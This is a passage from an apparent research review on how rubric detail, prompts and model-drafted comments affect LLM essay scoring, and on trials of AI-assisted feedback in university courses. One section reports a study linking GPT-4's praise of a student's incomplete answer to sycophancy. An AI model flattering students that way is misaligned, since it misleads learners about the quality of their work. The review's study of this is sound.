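Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, made the same three-way comparison with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They had the models mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities, giving them no rubric, a summary of what each grade requires, or the assignment's full rubric. They combined these three levels with different instructions about the usual spread of marks, such as the share of essays that earn a First, and about how the model should reach its mark, which made 27 prompts for each model.

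Rubric detail explained 57% of the variation in Gemini's error from one prompt to another, though that figure doesn't show whether more detail helped. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the effect of rubric detail was not statistically significant, and how the researchers told them to reach a mark mattered more.

The best and worst results at each university suggest that the level of detail a rubric needs depends on the essays. The errors below are root mean square errors, which weight large misses more heavily. The last column shows the error from giving every essay the average mark.

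| University | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error | Average mark for every essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric | 5.84 | Claude, no rubric | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | GPT-5.4, full rubric | 9.74 | Gemini, full rubric | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini, no rubric | 6.40 | Claude, no rubric | 10.19 | 7.02 |

Gemini with a full rubric gave the best result at one university and the worst at another. The prompts in the table also differed in their other instructions, so the rubric alone can't explain the gaps. The real gaps are probably smaller, because the researchers picked the extremes from many combinations tested on only about 50 essays per university. Still, a teacher can't assume that the best prompt at one university will work well at another.

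Short prompts also did well in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), which tested openly available models on essays from three public collections. The prompts contained either the complete rubric or only a list of traits and a scoring scale. When the models had to score several traits of each essay, the short prompt generally gave better agreement with human scores.

For short exam answers, however, Frohn, Burleigh and Chen (2025) found that models' scoring improved as rubrics became more detailed. *Automated Scoring of Short Answer Questions with Large Language Models* compared three rubrics on high-school answers in mathematics and English.

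One likely reason is that a rubric for a short answer can contain information the model lacks. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had inexpensive models answer 24 open-ended exam questions and then grade every answer, including their own. Removing parts of the rubric showed that nearly all of its effect came from the official answer. Without it, the reliability of the grades fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and the scores rose. Reliability here means consistency, not accuracy, but the result makes sense because a grader who doesn't know the right answer has to judge how convincing the reply sounds.

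An essay about free buses has no official answer, so its rubric can only describe qualities such as organisation and evidence, which many rubrics in a model's training data already describe. If the assignment required students to use a particular traffic survey, a line giving the survey's main finding might help a model grade the essay more than another paragraph on what makes evidence strong.

### Examples, context and separate questions

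Length is a crude measure of a rubric because a teacher can add many different things to it. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several kinds of rubric edits with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Only the models saw the edited rubrics, and the human scores stayed the same.

The models scored school essays from three assignments on four or five qualities each, such as organisation and word choice. In a second task, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether machine-written replies had followed an instruction, for example whether every chapter in a list came with a description.

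The models judged the qualities or questions either all in one request, each in a separate request, or each in a separate request with three scored examples and extra context. For one essay assignment, the context included how a committee had chosen the examples and an instruction to score even an unfinished essay on what the student had written.

Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of works that the model and the human put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. The essay figures below are averages of their results for 13 qualities.

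| Task and model | Everything in one request | Separate requests | Separate requests, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Following instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

For essays, the effects were small and depended on the model. Examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement by about 0.05. Ignoring ties, this means it put between two and three more pairs in every hundred in the right order. Examples and context did not raise Llama's agreement on average, and on one assignment they significantly lowered its agreement on organisation, word choice and sentence fluency. Separate requests raised Llama's average agreement by about 0.03 and barely changed GPT-4o's.

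Asking each question in a separate request helped enormously when models judged whether instructions had been followed. When they answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Adding examples made almost no difference, perhaps because each instruction had its own questions and the examples answered different ones. The evidence for asking about one criterion at a time therefore comes mostly from checklists, and a teacher who wants scores for an essay can expect a much smaller benefit.

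The order of the criteria may also matter. On two of the assignments, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more on the first two qualities, and slightly less on the last two, when it judged all four together than when it judged each separately. This could happen if it judged the first qualities carefully and those judgments then influenced the rest. But the pattern didn't hold for the remaining assignment, and the researchers never shuffled the list. Some of the later qualities were also harder for the models to judge separately, so position can't be the whole explanation.

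The test of examples has a similar gap, because Huynh and colleagues added examples and context together. They did vary the number of examples for overall essay scores. Cutting the original 10 to 18 examples to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on one assignment and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on a third. Only the examples for the first two assignments came with explanations of their scores. A few examples with explanations might help more than many with only scores, though the assignments differed in other ways too.

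Huynh and colleagues also asked whether splitting an overall score into several qualities helps. For the assignment with the most complicated rubric, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly better on most of the separate qualities than on the overall score, but this wasn't the case for the two with simpler rubrics. They suggest that splitting helps when the overall judgment is complicated. Llama's results don't support this, since its agreement on the overall score for that same assignment (0.576) was higher than on any separate quality. Different people gave the overall scores and the separate ones, so some of the differences in agreement may come from the markers rather than the rubric.

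Editing a rubric can't bring a model's scores much closer to human scores when the human graders disagree with each other. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's overall scores reached a tau of 0.792 for replies on which all three annotators had agreed, 0.559 when two had agreed, and only 0.220 when none had. If teachers can't agree on what earns a 4, they have to settle that before editing the rubric can help much.

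### A longer rubric from a model

Adding detail takes effort, so a teacher might ask a model to do it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, found that this made a model's verdicts agree much less with people's. They wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions, on topics from consumer advice to history, and collected reports from three commercial research assistants. Nine people judged whether the reports met the criteria, and the researchers compared these verdicts with a model's.

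They tested the original criteria, the same criteria with brief examples in brackets, and versions that a model had expanded with its own qualifications and examples. The figures are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "met" and "not met".

| Reports by | Original criteria | With short examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
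| Google's Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The short examples raised agreement by one to three points, and the expansion lowered it by 19 to 22. When the model could also answer "partially met", the examples raised agreement by three to four points and the expansion lowered it by 15 to 19.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues think the expansion changed what the criteria meant and what they emphasised. For example, a teacher's criterion might be "The essay supports its main claim with evidence," which a model expands to "The essay supports its main claim with recent, quantitative evidence from several credible sources." An essay with one excellent older source meets the teacher's criterion but fails the expanded one, so the model would grade it differently from the teacher even if it applied the expanded criterion correctly.

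The third verdict also lowered agreement, by about 16 to 19 points for criteria with examples. Part of that drop is automatic, because two judges have more ways to differ when there are three possible verdicts. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen 2.5 72B on students' short science answers. The model agreed well with experts when it had to separate right from wrong, and less well as the rubric distinguished more levels. Extra levels therefore lower agreement, even when they describe real differences.

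### Making five judges agree

Another way to improve a rubric is to have several models apply it and fix the parts they disagree on. This is cheap because it needs no human scores. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested the idea with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Before running the test, Han and Kim recorded their hypotheses and the results that would count as an effect, though they kept this record themselves rather than using an outside registry.

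The procedure had four steps:

1. A model split each rubric into separate clauses.
2. The judges passed or failed a sample of texts on every clause.
3. Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five and never more than half. If the sample contained texts that all five judges had passed and others that all five had failed, it could add them as examples.

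To check whether any rewriting would raise agreement, the researchers also had Opus rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those the procedure had not selected. They tested the rubrics on news summaries, medical conversations and casual conversations, all of which people had already rated. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha. To measure agreement with people, they compared the judges' combined verdict with the human ratings, using a different statistic for each collection.

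| Change from the original rubric | Agreement among the judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | -0.007 (-0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | -0.012 (-0.031 to 0.007) | -0.023 (-0.043 to -0.003) |
| Casual conversations | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (-0.011 to 0.023) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. A change in agreement among the judges counted as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only the news summaries met both conditions. On those summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses also beat the control by 0.074, which shows that the choice of clauses mattered. The fall in agreement with people on the medical conversations was not significant after Han and Kim corrected for the number of tests.

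The procedure could have had little effect on the medical results, because Opus rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the test items. For the news summaries, the procedure made the judges agree more with each other, as intended, but the researchers detected no improvement in the judges' agreement with the experts.

Suppose, for example, that a rubric for the bus essay requires "enough evidence". Three judges take this to mean a sufficient number of facts and pass the essay. Two take it to mean facts that prove the claim, and they fail the essay because higher ridership doesn't show that traffic fell. Six of the ten possible pairs of judges disagree, so the clause is near the top of the list for rewriting. The editor changes it to "The essay cites at least two facts", and now all five judges pass the essay, so no pairs disagree. But the teacher meant that the facts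 should prove the claim, so none of the judges now share her verdict, although two did before the change.

The judges' disagreement showed that the clause was ambiguous, but not which meaning the teacher intended. The examples can reinforce the error, because the procedure picked them from cases where the models already agreed. Huynh and colleagues used examples that people had scored, which are evidence of what people meant.

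It is also possible that the judges hadn't converged on a wrong reading. The combined verdict for the news summaries was the average of five scores, and averaging already cancels out some of the judges' individual quirks, so rewriting the rubric to remove them might add little. The control is weak evidence against this explanation. In all three collections, agreement with people was slightly lower after Opus rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote the others, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

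Han and Kim also had Opus rewrite each rubric once without information about disagreements, and told it not to add requirements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 in every collection, whereas *ResearchRubrics* reported large losses. The ban on new requirements may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different models and texts.

Awkward wording can cause errors that more detail would not fix. A reply met one medical criterion only if it did not ask the user for more information. In a check before the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply had asked for more information and therefore failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. A teacher can avoid this problem by wording a criterion so that "yes" always means the work is good.

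Revising a rubric against human scores seems to help. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), models compared their own scores and reasons with human scores on sample essays, then rewrote the rubric to reduce the differences. The largest gains in weighted kappa were 0.19 on TOEFL11 and 0.47 on another collection of essays. Rubrics revised from a simple starting version matched or beat detailed rubrics written by people. The largest gains aren't typical, and kappa can rise just because a model stops scoring too high or too low. But the method gives the model evidence of what the human markers wanted, which Han and Kim's procedure did not.

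Han and Kim's study and *ResearchRubrics* both tested models on mostly machine-written text, so their figures may not apply to students' essays. Student work contains more spelling mistakes and abandoned arguments, and its quality may vary more, which tends to make agreement easier. The risk that a rewritten rubric clause departs from its author's meaning probably carries over, because it depends on the rubric and the judge, not on who wrote the text. The benefit of examples is less certain, since on human essays they helped GPT-4o but not Llama.

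### What a total score rewards

Even when markers apply every criterion as intended, the total depends on how the rubric divides the points. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) breaks down one such total. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean on 16 criteria worth 100 points. School pupils wrote six of the essays, and GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 wrote six each. No model acted as a judge.

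The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the pupils' 53.44, a gap of 18.35. The gap came from very unequal contributions.

| Criterion | Points available | Pupils | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Formal register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | -1.18 |
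| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | -3.06 |

Spelling and register together account for 8.19 points, or 44.7% of the gap. The rubric gave half its points to expression, whereas the national framework the readers had based it on gives expression 10 points out of 45. Without the spelling and register criteria, the models would still have led, but by about 10 points out of 85.

The rubric was also most precise about the qualities that are easiest to count. An essay earned full marks for spelling if errors made up less than 1% of its words, and every reader gave every model essay full marks. Creative content earned either 0 or 10 points, described only as "yes" or "no". The readers agreed well on the total, with a reliability of 0.821 for their average, but poorly on creative content (0.405) and natural phrasing (0.231), so the pupils' advantage on those two qualities is uncertain.

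The gap may not hold for other essays. The sample included only two pupils from each of three school levels, and the models' lead shrank from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high-school level. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed each author's identity while scoring. Their scores may therefore partly reflect what they expected from a machine or a child.

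A model using a similar rubric might penalise pupils even more for their mistakes. The models tested in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* often scored grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters did.

The student with the bus essay would have reason to look at more than her total score. If her spelling is correct and her tone formal, she earns a combined 15 points for them under the Korean rubric. She loses only two points for using one piece of inappropriate evidence, such as the ridership figure that doesn't show a fall in traffic.

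## Rubric-based feedback in university courses

Most of the experiments so far compare a model's scores or comments with an expert's. A few trials have measured whether feedback leads to a better next draft, which is mainly what a student needs from it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The assistants commented on some essays with the help of FeedbackWriter, a system that uses GPT-4o to draft comments from the rubric.

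### From rubric item to comment

The course had two writing assignments. For one, students analysed either a price floor for almond milk or a tax on farms' water use, given that more people were buying oat milk. For the other, they found a recent news article about a market failure and proposed a remedy. For each assignment, they submitted a draft, received comments and submitted a revision for a grade.

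The rubrics tested economics and largely ignored prose. One item required students to explain that consumers and producers share the burden of the tax. The researchers and instructors had rewritten many items to include knowledge that the teaching assistants had from the course but the model lacked. For example, they replaced "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" with an instruction to explain why the policy causes deadweight loss (a loss to society that is not offset by anyone's gain) and to mention that the loss is large because the government bought the surplus.

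FeedbackWriter handles each item in three steps:

1. It finds the sentences in which the student tries to address the item.
2. It gives a reason and then judges whether the item is met or missing. An item counts as met only if every required element is present and correct.
3. It drafts a comment, which is praise if the item is met. Otherwise it is a question that points to the gap without giving away the answer.

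When a student discussed only the tax's effect on consumers, for example, the draft comment contained a question about who bears the burden and a suggestion to think about both sides of the market. The assistant sees the highlighted sentences, the verdict and the draft comment, next to a stock comment from earlier terms. The comment box starts empty, so the student sees only what the assistant inserts. The assistant can also reverse the verdict, edit the draft, request another or write a new comment.

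For the first assignment, the researchers randomly assigned some assistants to use FeedbackWriter with their sections. The others used the same interface without the model's suggestions, and the two groups switched for the second assignment. All the assistants had the rubric and the stock comments, so the trial shows what a model's drafts add when a person already has a rubric. It doesn't show how well the model would do alone or whether a rubric improves feedback.

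### A gain of five points

| Feedback | First draft | Final draft | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants alone | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Assistants with FeedbackWriter | 47% | 69% | 23 points |

After Lu and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first draft and for differences between assignments, students and assistants, FeedbackWriter's advantage was 5 percentage points, or roughly two more rubric items out of 35. They report an effect of 0.50 standard deviations, equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to about the 70th percentile. But the final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a 5-point gain is only about 0.3 standard deviations, which would move a student to about the 61st percentile. To get the larger figure, they probably divided the gain by the smaller variation that remains after the adjustments.

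GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same procedure it used to judge them for the assistants. The researchers chose this partly because the assistants' own marks varied too much. An expert who scored 60 of the essays by hand agreed with 84.6% of GPT-4o's judgments. However, GPT-4o's scores may repeat mistakes from the feedback it drafted. If GPT-4o wrongly required a certain phrase and an assistant passed on the comment, a student who added the phrase would score higher without improving the essay.

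Students also got more feedback when the assistants used FeedbackWriter. On first drafts for the first assignment, the assistants left an average of 10.5 comments instead of 6.6, and for the second, 15.1 instead of 7.5. The feedback averaged 286 words per essay, compared with 157 without the model. According to ratings by GPT-4.1, 89% of the comments about problems or solutions gave students something they could act on, compared with 76% without FeedbackWriter.

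The amount of feedback may explain part of the gain, but the type of comment seems to matter too. The revision scored about half a point higher for each extra criticism that an assistant took from the model. Praise from the model, stock comments and extra comments by the assistants were not significantly associated with the quality of the revision. This pattern is only suggestive, because the assistants chose how many comments of each kind to give.

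The assistants spent about as long on each essay with FeedbackWriter as without it. A university that adopted the system could therefore expect more feedback but no savings in staff time.

### What the assistants corrected

The assistants kept 88.7% of the model's verdicts. They could see each verdict before they made their own, which may have raised the agreement, although they told the researchers they judged the essay first. They reversed an average of 4.7 verdicts per first draft for the first assignment and only 0.7 for the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubric items in the second assignment, but the groups had switched by then, so different assistants were checking the model's verdicts.

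The assistants described the model as stricter than they were. They preferred this to leniency because they could easily dismiss a false complaint but might overlook a fault if the model had marked the item as met. The model could also be too lenient about terminology, often accepting "substitutes" when the instructors wanted "substitutes in consumption", meaning goods that buyers use in place of each other.

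The assistants also edited 806 comments after inserting them. Some of the model's questions were too vague for students who had nearly met a rubric item and might think they had fully met it, so one assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Others quoted the sentence that needed work or cut explanations that students were likely to skip. When a student had missed a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several comments with one about the concept. The model had assessed each item separately, so its comments could list several missing items without connecting them to the same misunderstanding.

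### Longer comments and higher ratings

People may rate model feedback highly because it tends to be longer. *FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 69 argumentative essays by American high school seniors. Fourteen writing instructors and four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, commented on the essays under the same instructions. For each essay, they all received the same three goals to address, such as the claim or the evidence. The models' comments averaged 87 words and the instructors' 38.

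Two other instructors then rated 105 of the comments from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The table shows how much higher they rated the models' comments about particular sentences.

| Quality | Models' lead | Models' lead, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| Actionability | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of content | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.17 |
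| Tone | -0.19 | -0.03 |

To adjust for length, the researchers estimated how much the rating rose with each extra word, which was 0.033 points for specificity. Judging from the published figures, the models' rated comments were about 42 words longer, so length would account for 1.4 points of their 1.85-point lead.

The adjustment for length probably removes too much of the models' advantage. The researchers estimated the effect of length from all the comments, without separating the models' from the instructors'. Because the models wrote most of the long comments, any other advantage they had would also make length look more valuable. Extra words can also be useful. It takes longer to explain that the new bus riders may have walked before than to write "weak evidence". The results show that length and quality are hard to separate, but they don't show that the models' advantage comes only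 from length.

Longer feedback can still be harder to use. On a standard readability formula, the instructors' comments scored at about an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level, while the models' comments scored at university level. GPT-5.2 and Claude attached comments to more than 80% of the average essay's text, compared with 43% for the instructors. A student who sees nearly every sentence highlighted may not know where to begin, although the instructors and models all had to rank their three most urgent points as well.

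The ratings came from only five essays, and the two raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.36. Liu and colleagues didn't have anyone revise an essay, so they can't say which comments would have led to better drafts. They caution against using the ratings to justify replacing instructors.

### Feedback from a model alone

In an experiment at the University of Zurich, students who received feedback from a model improved less in revision than those who received it from a teacher. Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, randomly assigned 90 students in a lecture course on education to receive feedback from a teacher, another student or GPT-4. The students had written about a fictional evaluation of a school and could revise their text after reading the feedback.

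The researchers made the three kinds of feedback as similar as they could. All feedback used the same nine criteria, each scored from 0 to 2, and included short comments on at least three of them and a final paragraph of 120 to 200 words. GPT-4 also had the lecture slides, readings and other course materials. The students did not know who had written their feedback. All of them reviewed another student's text before they received any feedback, because reviewing can itself improve a student's writing.

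Four people then scored the drafts and revisions for content, argumentation and formal quality, such as correct references. The figures for revisions below are adjusted for differences between the groups' first drafts.

| Quality | Average first draft | Revised after teacher feedback | Revised after GPT-4 feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentation (out of 4) | 2.56 | 3.04 | 2.59 |
| Formal quality (out of 6) | 4.16 | 4.64 | 4.17 |

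By these measures, the students who got GPT-4's feedback hardly improved the arguments or formal quality of their writing. For formal quality, feedback from other students worked about as well as feedback from teachers. The source of the feedback made no significant difference to content. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed small differences.

The students rated GPT-4's feedback 8.49 out of 10 for fairness and the teachers' 6.69, although the teachers' feedback led to better arguments. They also accepted other students' feedback more readily than the teachers'. Weidlich and colleagues suggest that feedback from GPT-4 and other students may have sounded less judgmental, but they did not measure its tone. Students with more positive attitudes towards feedback in general improved their arguments the most after hearing from a teacher, so useful criticism may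 have put off some of the others.

The Michigan and Zurich results are compatible because the studies tested different uses of the model. In Michigan, a person chose and corrected the model's comments, which were then compared with that person's unaided feedback. In Zurich, the model replaced the person. The Zurich form also kept everyone's feedback short, which removed the model's usual advantage in length. The Michigan rubric named the economic points an essay had to make, and a model can check those more easily than whether an argument is coherent.

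### Errors in a statistics exam

When no teacher checks the comments, the student also receives the model's mistakes. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) counted these mistakes in a mock exam at the University of Munich. Seventy students answered up to 38 statistics questions, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 commented on each answer. The model had the instructors' solutions and scoring guidelines.

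The researchers found errors in 167 of the 2,389 comments, or 7%. They counted anything that might confuse a beginner as an error, including a single wrong word. Errors appeared in about 11% of the comments on incorrect answers, where students most needed help, and in fewer than 3% of those on correct answers.

Two questions produced 64 of the errors. In one, the model used figures from an earlier table. In the other, it read a yes-or-no variable for whether a household had children as the number of children. It also told ten students that 0.3021 euros was wrong because the answer was 30 cents. Students can probably recognise that mistake, but they are less likely to notice when a fluent explanation misstates a statistical concept. In a later survey, 93% of respondents called the feedback useful.

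The comments were also inconsistent, giving some students more help than others in understanding the same mistake. Three students chose the mean and the median as measures of central tendency but left out the mode. The model told one about the omission and reminded them to check every option. Another also got an explanation of what central tendency and dispersion mean, and the third got definitions of all three measures.

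The researchers examined 276 comments in detail and found praise or another personal remark in 68%. These remarks were more common when the answer had earned full points, but the model also wrote "Good work" to one of the students who had left out the mode. Herklotz and colleagues connect such praise with sycophancy. But the platform's instructions told GPT-4 to use positive, motivating language throughout, and the student had got two of the three measures right. Whether the praise was excessive depends partly on how well she could be expected to do.

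### Better drafts and better writers

The writing teacher John Warner argues in his essay *Feedback* that rubric-based feedback helps students satisfy the rubric but does little to develop them as writers. For years he scored first-year students' essays on a detailed rubric and added comments in the margins and at the end. He could coach students to a decent grade on each assignment, but he saw "vanishingly little transfer" of the deeper concepts he was trying to teach. He now responds as a reader and editor, telling students what a piece achieves and asking them to work out why it turned out that way.

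Warner's evidence comes from his own classroom, where he changed several things at once, including the role of grades, which he thinks had discouraged students from reflecting on his comments. So his experience can't show that the rubric was the problem. His objection to rubrics also applies to rubric feedback from people. He rejects feedback from models for a separate reason. He believes that writing is communication between minds and that a model can't read, and he wouldn't use a model's feedback even as a supplement.

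The Michigan trial supports the point he readily grants, that rubric feedback can improve work graded against the rubric, but it provides little evidence about the rest of his argument. The day after the revisions were due, students could take an optional test on the economics they had written about. Those who had received feedback through FeedbackWriter averaged 59% and the others 56%, a difference that was not significant. The university's own account of the trial, France (2026), *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential*, includes better "learning outcomes" among the headline benefits, but this test doesn't support that claim.

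The main analysis of the test scores compared students whose final drafts were equally good, so it would miss anything students learned because FeedbackWriter helped them write a better draft. Any missed effect is probably small, because a final draft that scored ten points higher went with a test score only about one point higher. A five-point improvement in the draft would therefore predict a test gain of about half a point.

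The test covered economics rather than writing, which was reasonable for the course. If a student learns from a comment that producers also bear part of a tax, satisfying the rubric is much of what her teacher wants. Lu and colleagues expect the system to be less effective for writing that depends on style or narrative. Warner's objection is stronger for a writing course, where a student has to recognise problems no one has listed for her.

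Meyer and colleagues came closer to testing this in a trial with 459 German secondary students. Some of the students received feedback from GPT-3.5 on an argumentative essay, and all of them later wrote about a different topic. But *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites the trial for an improvement in the revised essay, of 0.19 standard deviations compared with no feedback. Students may also lose confidence as writers even as their scores rise. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a study in which students who used ChatGPT scored higher but had a weaker sense of the writers they hoped to become in their second language.

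Warner also asks what teachers signal to students by sending them to a model for feedback. The Zurich experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers hid the source of the feedback. They cite earlier work by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students thought less of feedback after learning that an AI had written it. In Michigan, students knew that the assistants used an AI tool but not which comments came from it, and the researchers didn't ask how the students felt about this.

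To test Warner's main objection, researchers could give one group of students rubric-based comments for a term and another group a reader's response without a rubric. Both groups would then write a new essay without help, and markers who didn't know which group each student was in would judge it. The markers would need to look beyond a rubric's total score, which can depend heavily on spelling and formal tone. For example, they could check whether the student avoided another inference like the one from bus ridership to traffic.
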